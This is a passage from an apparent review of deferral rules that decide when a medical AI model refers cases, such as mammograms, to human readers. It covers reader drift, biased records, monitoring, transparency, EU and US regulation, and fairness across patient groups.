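*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* studies faster changes, such as those in accuracy as readers tire. The best rule still compares the reader's accuracy with the model's, but the reader's accuracy now depends on the case's position in the session. The paper tests two ways to learn this rule. One gives the network a separate "defer" output for each position. The other, the history-based version from the earlier replay of real answers, uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier cases, including feedback on the reader's answers.

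The main test used sequences of 50 everyday photographs. The readers were simulated, but their accuracy followed the records of three real people. The table shows system accuracy and includes, for comparison, a learned policy that ignores time.

| Reader's accuracy over the session | Policy that ignores time | Separate outputs | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
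| Collapses late on | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Drops briefly, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Declines in the second half | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning in advance how a session usually goes. Feedback on the reader's answers added at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when a reader departed from the usual pattern, but the recurrent network's lead over the policy that ignored time still shrank. When accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five images, that lead fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points for the second reader and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third.

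The simpler version, with separate outputs, worked better in longer sessions than the recurrent network. When the researchers added ten images to the 50 used in training and made the third reader 10 points less accurate than at the end of the original session, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the policy that ignored time. The simpler version reused its last output for the added images and stayed ahead in every test of this kind.

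The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Only 18 of the 2,571 people in the data set had lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the three people came from that group. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the simulated reader followed a weekly pattern from a study of radiology residents. Realistic changes were too small to affect referral decisions over the week, so the researchers amplified them until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With the amplified changes, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

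The paper doesn't include a plain threshold, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse than either kind of policy. It also leaves out the slower changes that come with new staff, further training or a growing habit of agreeing with the software.

### Records that the rule itself selects

Once a hospital introduces a referral rule, its radiologists read mainly the cases that the rule refers instead of every case, so new records contain few human readings of the rest. This gap matters most when radiologists also use information that the model lacks.

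Suppose a clinic has 1,000 mammograms with faint shadows, and the model gets 70% of them right. The clinic uses the model's reading unless the woman has reported a lump, in which case staff send the image to a radiologist. This happens in 100 cases, and the radiologist, knowing where the lump is, gets 95 of them right. On the other 900 images, the radiologist would be right only 60% of the time.

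The clinic then retrains its policy on records that contain 100 human answers on faint shadows, 95% of them correct, but nothing about lumps. The new policy therefore estimates the radiologist's accuracy on faint shadows at 95% and refers all 1,000, although the radiologist's true accuracy on the full set is 63.5%.

| | Images read by radiologist | Radiologist's errors | Model's errors | Total errors |
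|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 5 | 270 | 275 |
| After retraining | 1,000 | 365 | 0 | 365 |

This mistake would eventually correct itself, because the clinic now collects human answers on every faint shadow. But if a policy underestimates readers on some kind of image and stops referring it, the mistake would persist, because no new answers arrive to raise the estimate. The expert-drift paper suggests occasional referrals just to collect feedback, and the random choices in Dang and colleagues' system serve the same purpose.

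Changing the deferral rule can also change how readers perform, because it changes which images they see. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy rare in the training data, its share of the referred images rose from 53% to 91% under a confidence threshold and from 51% to 90% under a learned policy. They had also found that people become less accurate on the more common class when the mix is uneven. Human answers collected under one rule may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy under another, even if the readers and the pool of images stay the same.

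A threshold doesn't use human answers, but a hospital can still recalibrate it badly if recent records lack some diagnoses. Women the model clears don't have biopsies, so a missed cancer counts as a correct answer until it is diagnosed. Recalibrating on recent records would then make the model's confidence look more justified than it is.

### What incomplete records can still show

Palomba and colleagues show that a hospital with records of this kind can compare the human's answer with the model's on each referred case, provided it can run the model on those cases too. In a hate-speech test with a referral rate of 10%, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the referred posts. Since only a tenth of the posts went to people, this raised the accuracy of the whole system by about 3 points.

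In other settings, the hospital may have only the model's answers on kept cases and only human answers on referred ones. It can then compare cases just on either side of the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the cases just barely kept, and radiologists are right on 92% of those just barely referred. If the cases are otherwise alike, referral adds about 12 points of accuracy at the cut-off, so the hospital would gain accuracy by referring slightly more cases.

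The method works for any rule that compares a score with a cut-off, including a learned one. It assumes that human and model accuracy both change smoothly with the score. It also assumes that the score alone decides who handles the case, which would not hold with the overrides for women with lumps. The method needs many cases near the cut-off. Most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on real data were not statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small. The method also can't show how readers would do on cases far from the cut-off.

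### Information that only the human had

The lumps in the example are a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the human's decision and the outcome. Recent research has dealt with this problem mainly for treatment decisions, where records show what happened to each patient under the treatment they received but not under the alternative. If doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who seemed frail but didn't record the frailty, the drug will look worse in the records than it is.

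Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, start by assuming a limit, Λ, on how strong the hidden factor can be. It can multiply or divide the odds of a patient receiving the treatment, as predicted from the recorded facts, by at most Λ. If Λ is 2, for example, the hidden factor can at most double or halve those odds. The method then uses the records and this limit to calculate the best and worst average outcome that each option could have for patients like this one.

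In their example, the outcome lies between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it, where higher is better. The two ranges overlap by 7 points and together cover 13, so the method sets the target for deferral at 7/13, or 0.54. The midpoints favor treatment, and after an adjustment for the width of the ranges, the targets for treating and not treating are 0.61 and 0.39. The system follows the largest target, so it would narrowly choose to treat this patient without asking a doctor. If the ranges overlapped more, it would defer.

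*When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) presents an earlier method that calculates the cost of deferral partly from each patient's outcome. In the same example, that cost is −12 for a patient whose outcome was 17 and −4 for one whose outcome was 9, although their recorded facts are identical. Li and colleagues' method uses the same targets for both patients. On partly simulated data, it deferred less than a third as often as the earlier method and achieved better outcomes. On fully simulated data, it also remained stable when the assumed limit was far from the true one.

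This method is closer to an uncertainty threshold than to learned deferral, because it defers when the records aren't enough to determine which option is better and doesn't estimate how well the doctor would choose. Its value calculation still depends on the doctor, since it assumes that whoever receives the case decides as the doctors in the records did. The records also aren't enough to determine the right value of Λ. The method would need adapting for screening, because a radiologist's reading doesn't change whether a woman has cancer.

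### Matching signals to failures

No single measure would catch all of these problems. The table lists a signal for each and the main thing it can miss.

| Failure | Signal | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift on new images | Change in the referral rate | Errors that leave the scores unchanged |
| Model is confidently wrong | Errors in a random sample of kept cases | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
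| Policy misjudges the readers | Gap between predicted and actual reader accuracy on referred cases | Cases that the policy wrongly keeps |
| Readers' accuracy changes | Results on a fixed set of old images with known answers | Problems that occur only in daily work |
| Records omit some kinds of case | Number of human answers for each kind, including kept cases | Differences that nobody recorded |

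A clinic that ranks each day's cases and refers the top 150 should track the score of the lowest-ranked case it refers. It can't use the referral rate as a warning, because that rate never changes. If that case's score used to correspond to a model confidence of 0.90 and now corresponds to 0.97, the model has become more confident overall, and the clinic needs to find out whether the model has also become more accurate.

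A learned policy predicts how accurate readers will be, which provides a check that a threshold lacks. If the policy predicts 95% accuracy on referred cases and the readers achieve 85%, something has changed. Testing the readers on the fixed set of old images can help identify the cause. If they still do well, the new images are the more likely cause; if they do worse than before, the readers have probably changed. A hospital that uses a threshold can make the same comparison, but it has to record the readers' normal accuracy itself.

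Random samples of kept cases are the most direct check on confident errors, but in screening they contain few cancers. If the clinic with 1,000 cases a day refers 150 and also sends a random 1% of the rest to a radiologist, it collects about 2,000 extra readings in a year. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, those readings would include only about 18 cancers. The sample would soon show if the model had started to flag too many healthy women, but an increase in missed cancers could go unnoticed for years.

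### Do fewer parts make a rule more robust?

The claim is most convincing for records. A threshold can't learn a false pattern from a biased set of human answers because it doesn't learn from them. It also gives an attacker less to exploit than a learned router, which can be manipulated. However, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes research on defences with guarantees.

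For new images, the advantage is mostly that a hospital can repair the rule more easily. Both approaches rely on the model's probabilities, so an overconfident model can undermine either.

The claim is only partly true when readers change. A threshold has no detailed estimates of human accuracy to go out of date, but its cut-off often includes an average. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the referral cost was 0.09, including a human error rate of 4%, so the cut-off was a confidence of 0.91. If the readers' error rate rises to 10%, the cost becomes 0.15 and the cut-off should fall to 0.85. A hospital that leaves it at 0.91 will refer cases that the model would handle at lower cost. Adjusting the cut-off also cannot correct a ranking that puts group C ahead of group B.

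A learned policy can correct such mistakes in time only if the hospital can measure them quickly enough. Fifty readings of group C would reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 65%, and a service that refers 200 such cases a day would have them within hours if it also had the correct answers. Differences in which cancers readers miss take much longer to measure, since even a 10-point difference can require records from 22,000 screened women, as calculated earlier. A service that screens that many women a year could need a full year of records, and some readers may leave before the policy learns which cancers they miss.

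## Transparency, accountability and fairness

A clinic has to explain its referral rule to patients, staff and inspectors. Thresholds make this easier, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. The whole rule can be stated in one sentence, such as "A radiologist reads every mammogram that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and the model decides the rest."

Suppose the model clears a woman whose cancer appears a year later. The clinic can look up her score, say 0.08, and tell her that it fell below the cut-off of 0.1. It can also use its stored scores to work out the effect of a different cut-off. If 40 of its 1,000 daily cases score between 0.05 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.05 would have sent her mammogram to a radiologist but added 40 readings a day. If the clinic then changes the cut-off, the meeting minutes can record who decided and why.

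Auditing is also simple. The clinic can count the model's errors on the cases it didn't refer using only scores and later diagnoses, without knowing which radiologist missed which cancer.

A learned deferral policy is harder to correct than an uncertainty threshold. Retraining it to refer a type of case it missed may change other referrals too, and the developers can find out which ones only by rerunning old cases.

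### What the cut-off leaves unexplained

A threshold explains why no radiologist read a mammogram that scored 0.08, but not why the network gave it that score. A learned deferral policy may use the same network, in which case using a threshold instead makes only the last step of the decision easier to follow.

A simple cut-off can also hide a medical choice. The cautious-sounding rule "The model decides alone when it is at least 95% confident" lets the model clear women with a cancer probability of up to 5%, more than five times the average. If 500 women a year have a probability between 1% and 5%, averaging 2%, there are about ten cancer cases that no expert reads. The rule treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false recall, although perhaps nobody at the clinic decided that. Separate cut-offs that reflect the unequal harms of these errors are just as easy to state and make the choice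 explicit.

An audit that leaves out human decisions also can't show whether referral helped, but pooled records, without names, are enough to check that.

Some learned rules are as easy to read as a threshold. CoDoC's referral intervals can be stated in one sentence, and one rule in Sun and colleagues' study, which used only the name of the finding, was a list of 14 choices. Lack of transparency is therefore an objection mainly to policies in which a network examines the whole image, and much less to learned rules in general.

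### What a learned policy must explain

A clinic that uses a threshold has to record the score, the cut-off and the model version in the case file. A learned policy also depends on an estimate of human accuracy, so the clinic has to know whose readings the estimate is based on, how many of those readings were of the same kind of image, and who determined the correct answers.

When the policy chooses among readers, explaining a referral can involve explaining a judgment about a particular reader's skill. Suppose it sends calcifications to Dr. B because it estimates that Dr. A is worse at them. Dr. A may reasonably ask for the evidence, which could be limited. In the earlier example of ten radiologists who share 10,000 double-read mammograms, each sees about 18 cancers. One who finds 16 has a sensitivity of 89%, and one who finds 14 has a sensitivity of 78%. The policy will still produce an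 estimate for each, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 65% to 99% and from 52% to 94%, so we can't tell from these records which of the two is better.

Montreuil and colleagues list unclear accountability among the risks of sharing decisions between a model and a human. A learned deferral policy adds another possible source of error. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the model would have caught, the radiologist made the mistake, but the policy may have referred the case because it overestimated the radiologist's accuracy. Investigators can determine whether this happened only if the system stored its accuracy estimates for both the model and the radiologist when it made the referral.

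### Using records of staff errors

Hospitals keep radiologists' readings for patient care and quality checks, but learned deferral uses them to predict how employees will perform. A hospital will usually need a legal basis other than consent for this use, because a radiologist may not feel free to refuse an employer. The European Data Protection Board raises the same problem for work relationships generally in its guidelines on consent. The hospital should also tell staff exactly what it plans to do with the records.

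Appraising readers is the most sensitive use of these records, because a reader's error rate also depends on how hard the assigned cases are. Readers who expect the records to affect their careers may recall more women to avoid a recorded miss, which would add false recalls and distort the next set of training data. A hospital could promise to keep the policy's estimates out of appraisals, but managers would still have to act if the records clearly showed that one reader was missing half of all cancers.

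Pooling the readings protects individual readers better than keeping each reader's results separate, and it is enough for a rule like CoDoC, but the system can no longer match cases to readers. In a very small clinic, pooling protects almost nobody. If there are only two radiologists and each knows their own error rate, each can work out the other's from the pooled results.

Deferrals could also compromise patients' privacy. Soen and colleagues point out that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal demographic information about applicants. A policy that refers one group of patients far more often than others could likewise reveal patients' demographic information.

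### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed requirements. Diagnostic software generally needs an outside assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 therefore classes it as high-risk.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2028 for the other high-risk systems, which are in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly bought time.

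The table shows what four of the Act's requirements would probably mean for a referral rule.

| Requirement | Threshold rule | Learned policy, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Staff understand the model's limits and can override or stop it | Staff understand how the policy estimates readers' accuracy |
| Automatic records (Article 12) | Score, cut-off and model version | Estimated accuracy of the reader |
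| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Why the developers chose the cut-off | Source of the human answers and the training objective |
| Changes planned in advance (Article 43) | Permitted range of cut-offs | When, on what data and with what tests to retrain |

Article 14 requires a person to check every result only in some biometric uses. It doesn't by itself forbid a model from clearing mammograms without human review, though health laws may.

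A clinic can safely move the cut-off by a documented decision only within the range that the manufacturer's assessment covers. A change outside that range could count as a substantial modification to a high-risk system, in which case the clinic can take on the provider's legal duties. This weakens the claim that clinics can easily adjust thresholds.

A policy that chooses among named readers may fall under Annex III, which includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behavior or evaluates their performance. If it does, the earlier deadline applies, and the hospital has to inform the affected staff before using the policy. A threshold combined with a rota would avoid this.

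In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-reading software as a medical device. Manufacturers have often kept such models locked because changing one can require a new review. Under a 2022 law, they can instead ask the FDA to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for testing them and assess their risks and benefits. A plan can cover adaptations to a single site, so a manufacturer could in principle include refitting CoDoC's cut-offs on local records. Retraining outside the plan could require a new submission.

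Federal quality standards for mammography require the report on each exam to name the physician who interpreted it. This appears to rule out leaving a mammogram to the model alone, whichever deferral rule is used.

### How a threshold can widen gaps between groups

The same cut-off can still affect groups differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In the X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube or other device, and models did worst on patients with the fluid but no device. This group matters most because it includes patients who are still undiagnosed and untreated.

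As the models kept fewer cases, their average accuracy on those cases rose in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group often improved little. In a test on pairs of sentences, keeping only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell. On the X-rays, it rose at some cut-offs and fell at others.

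A threshold removes only the answers a model is unsure of, so it lowers accuracy on a group's remaining cases when the model is often confidently wrong about that group. Jones and colleagues prove that if a group's confidence values follow a common symmetric pattern, raising the threshold lowers this accuracy whenever the model is less than 50% accurate on the group before any answers are removed.

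These results cover only the cases the model keeps, and the whole system can behave differently. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have fluid and a device, and another 100 have fluid but no device. In the group with a device, the model is confident in 82 cases and correct in 80 of them, and it is correct in 10 of the other 18. In the group without a device, it is confident in 45 cases and correct in 15 of them, and it is correct in 25 of the other 55. The clinic refers every case where the model is unsure to readers, who get 90% of those cases right.

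| | With a device | Without a device | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 90.0% | 40.0% | 50.0 points |
| Cases the model keeps | 97.6% | 33.3% | 64.3 points |
| Model and readers together | 96.2% | 64.5% | 31.7 points |

The threshold widens the gap on kept cases but narrows it across all patients. If readers were right on only half of the referred patients without a device, the overall gap would be 53.7 points, wider than with the model alone. The model is also confidently wrong on thirty patients without a device, and no reader will see those cases.

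Jones and colleagues largely closed the accuracy gaps between groups by training models to minimize the error of the worst group, which requires group labels during training. When accuracy was similar across groups before any cases were deferred, applying thresholds improved accuracy for every group.

Medical results are more mixed. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) compares patients aged 60 and over with younger patients, using 24,947 images of skin lesions. For an ordinary model, the accuracy gap between the groups shrank as the researchers removed uncertain cases. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups started with a smaller gap and lower accuracy, but its gap grew as they removed uncertain cases. Training for the worst-performing group helped with some diagnoses and slightly widened the gap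 for others. A model that looks fair when it decides every case may therefore be less fair once a threshold is in place.

The choice of confidence score also affects which groups' cases reach a human. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions. On birds pictured against matching or mismatched backgrounds, they set a cut-off to keep about 80% of images. When the score was the margin between the two best answers, coverage (the share of images kept) was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-covered group than on average. Switching to the strength of the best answer alone cut this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate on kept images by about 2 points. On a second collection, the same switch raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points. Adding random noise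 to a score also evens out coverage, so equal referral rates don't prove that a rule is better for anyone.

#### When a neutral cut-off may be unlawful

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyze uncertainty thresholds under British equality law. A uniform rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and isn't a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. They argue that referring one group's cases more often to a slower and less consistent human process can be such a disadvantage. The organization would then have to show why it would not be enough to recalibrate the model, use separate cut-offs for different groups or show the prediction with a warning. Separate cut-offs are also legally risky, because British law generally accepts no justification for less favorable treatment based on race or sex.

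Their examples are loans and reoffending, where a human can't predict the outcome any better than the model. In breast screening, patients may be better off being referred, because the radiologist may have their earlier mammograms. The group with more reason to complain could then be the one whose cases are not referred because the model is confident in wrong predictions.

### Can a learned policy correct the gap?

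A learned deferral policy can take into account that human decision-makers are less reliable for some groups. Madras and colleagues tested this on defendants' records, comparing error rates by race, and on health insurance records, comparing them by age. The simulated human decision-makers had information that the model lacked and made fewer errors overall than the model did (24% against 29% for defendants, 16% against 21% for patients). In one version, they trained the simulated humans to be strongly biased, and in another they flipped 30% of the humans' answers for younger defendants or male patients.

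Learned deferral with a penalty for unequal error rates achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a rule with a constant referral cost. When the humans were unreliable for one group, it referred fewer cases from that group. The most accurate learned systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst subgroup. However, the humans' unreliability was simulated, and it followed age or sex more closely than real prejudice would.

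*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that includes mammograms, comparing women aged up to 55 with older women on 5,152 images. Its fairness score is the area under the ROC curve minus a penalty for differences between groups. Both columns average over all coverage levels.

| Method | Area under the curve | Fairness score | Penalty |
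|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learned deferral | 86.2 | 82.5 | 3.7 |
| Learned deferral with a fairness term | 92.0 | 88.6 | 3.4 |
| New method, which can also combine answers | 92.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 |

The fairness scores differ by up to 7 points, but the penalty barely changes, so most of the gain came from better accuracy for everyone. The study again used simulated clinicians, who were 92% accurate for younger women and 98% accurate for older women. It did not include a plain uncertainty threshold.

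Learned policies can also pick up human bias, most easily through the labels treated as correct. Suppose 100 women have a disease, and the model finds 80 of them while the doctors find 70. A panel with the same blind spot as the doctors labels 20 of the 30 women the doctors missed as healthy. Only 80 women are now recorded as having the disease, so the doctors' recorded sensitivity rises to 87.5% (70 of 80). If the model found 64 of those 80, its recorded sensitivity is 80%. A policy learned from these records therefore sends such women to the doctors, although the model finds more of the cases. An uncertainty threshold doesn't use the doctors' measured performance, but a model trained on the panel's labels may learn the same blind spot. Confirming diagnoses with biopsies and long follow-up reduces the problem for both methods.

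Pesenti and colleagues found that accuracy on smooth galaxies, the more common class, fell from 72% to 62%. This drop reflects a different kind of human bias, which concerns the mix of answers rather than prejudice against a group of patients. Both thresholds and learned policies can cause it.

Under either approach, a hospital has to check results by group, but the groups in its records may not show the largest differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model for detecting enlarged hearts ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups that researchers discovered in the data. This spread was wider than the one between groups defined by recorded attributes, although differences in how common the condition was may explain part of it. In one subgroup, the model flagged almost everyone, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a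 specificity of 1.7%.

Checking a screening service's sensitivity in different groups takes time because small groups have few cancers. If 22,000 women are screened, a group that makes up a tenth of them has about 20 cancers. If the service finds 18 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from about 68% to 99%.
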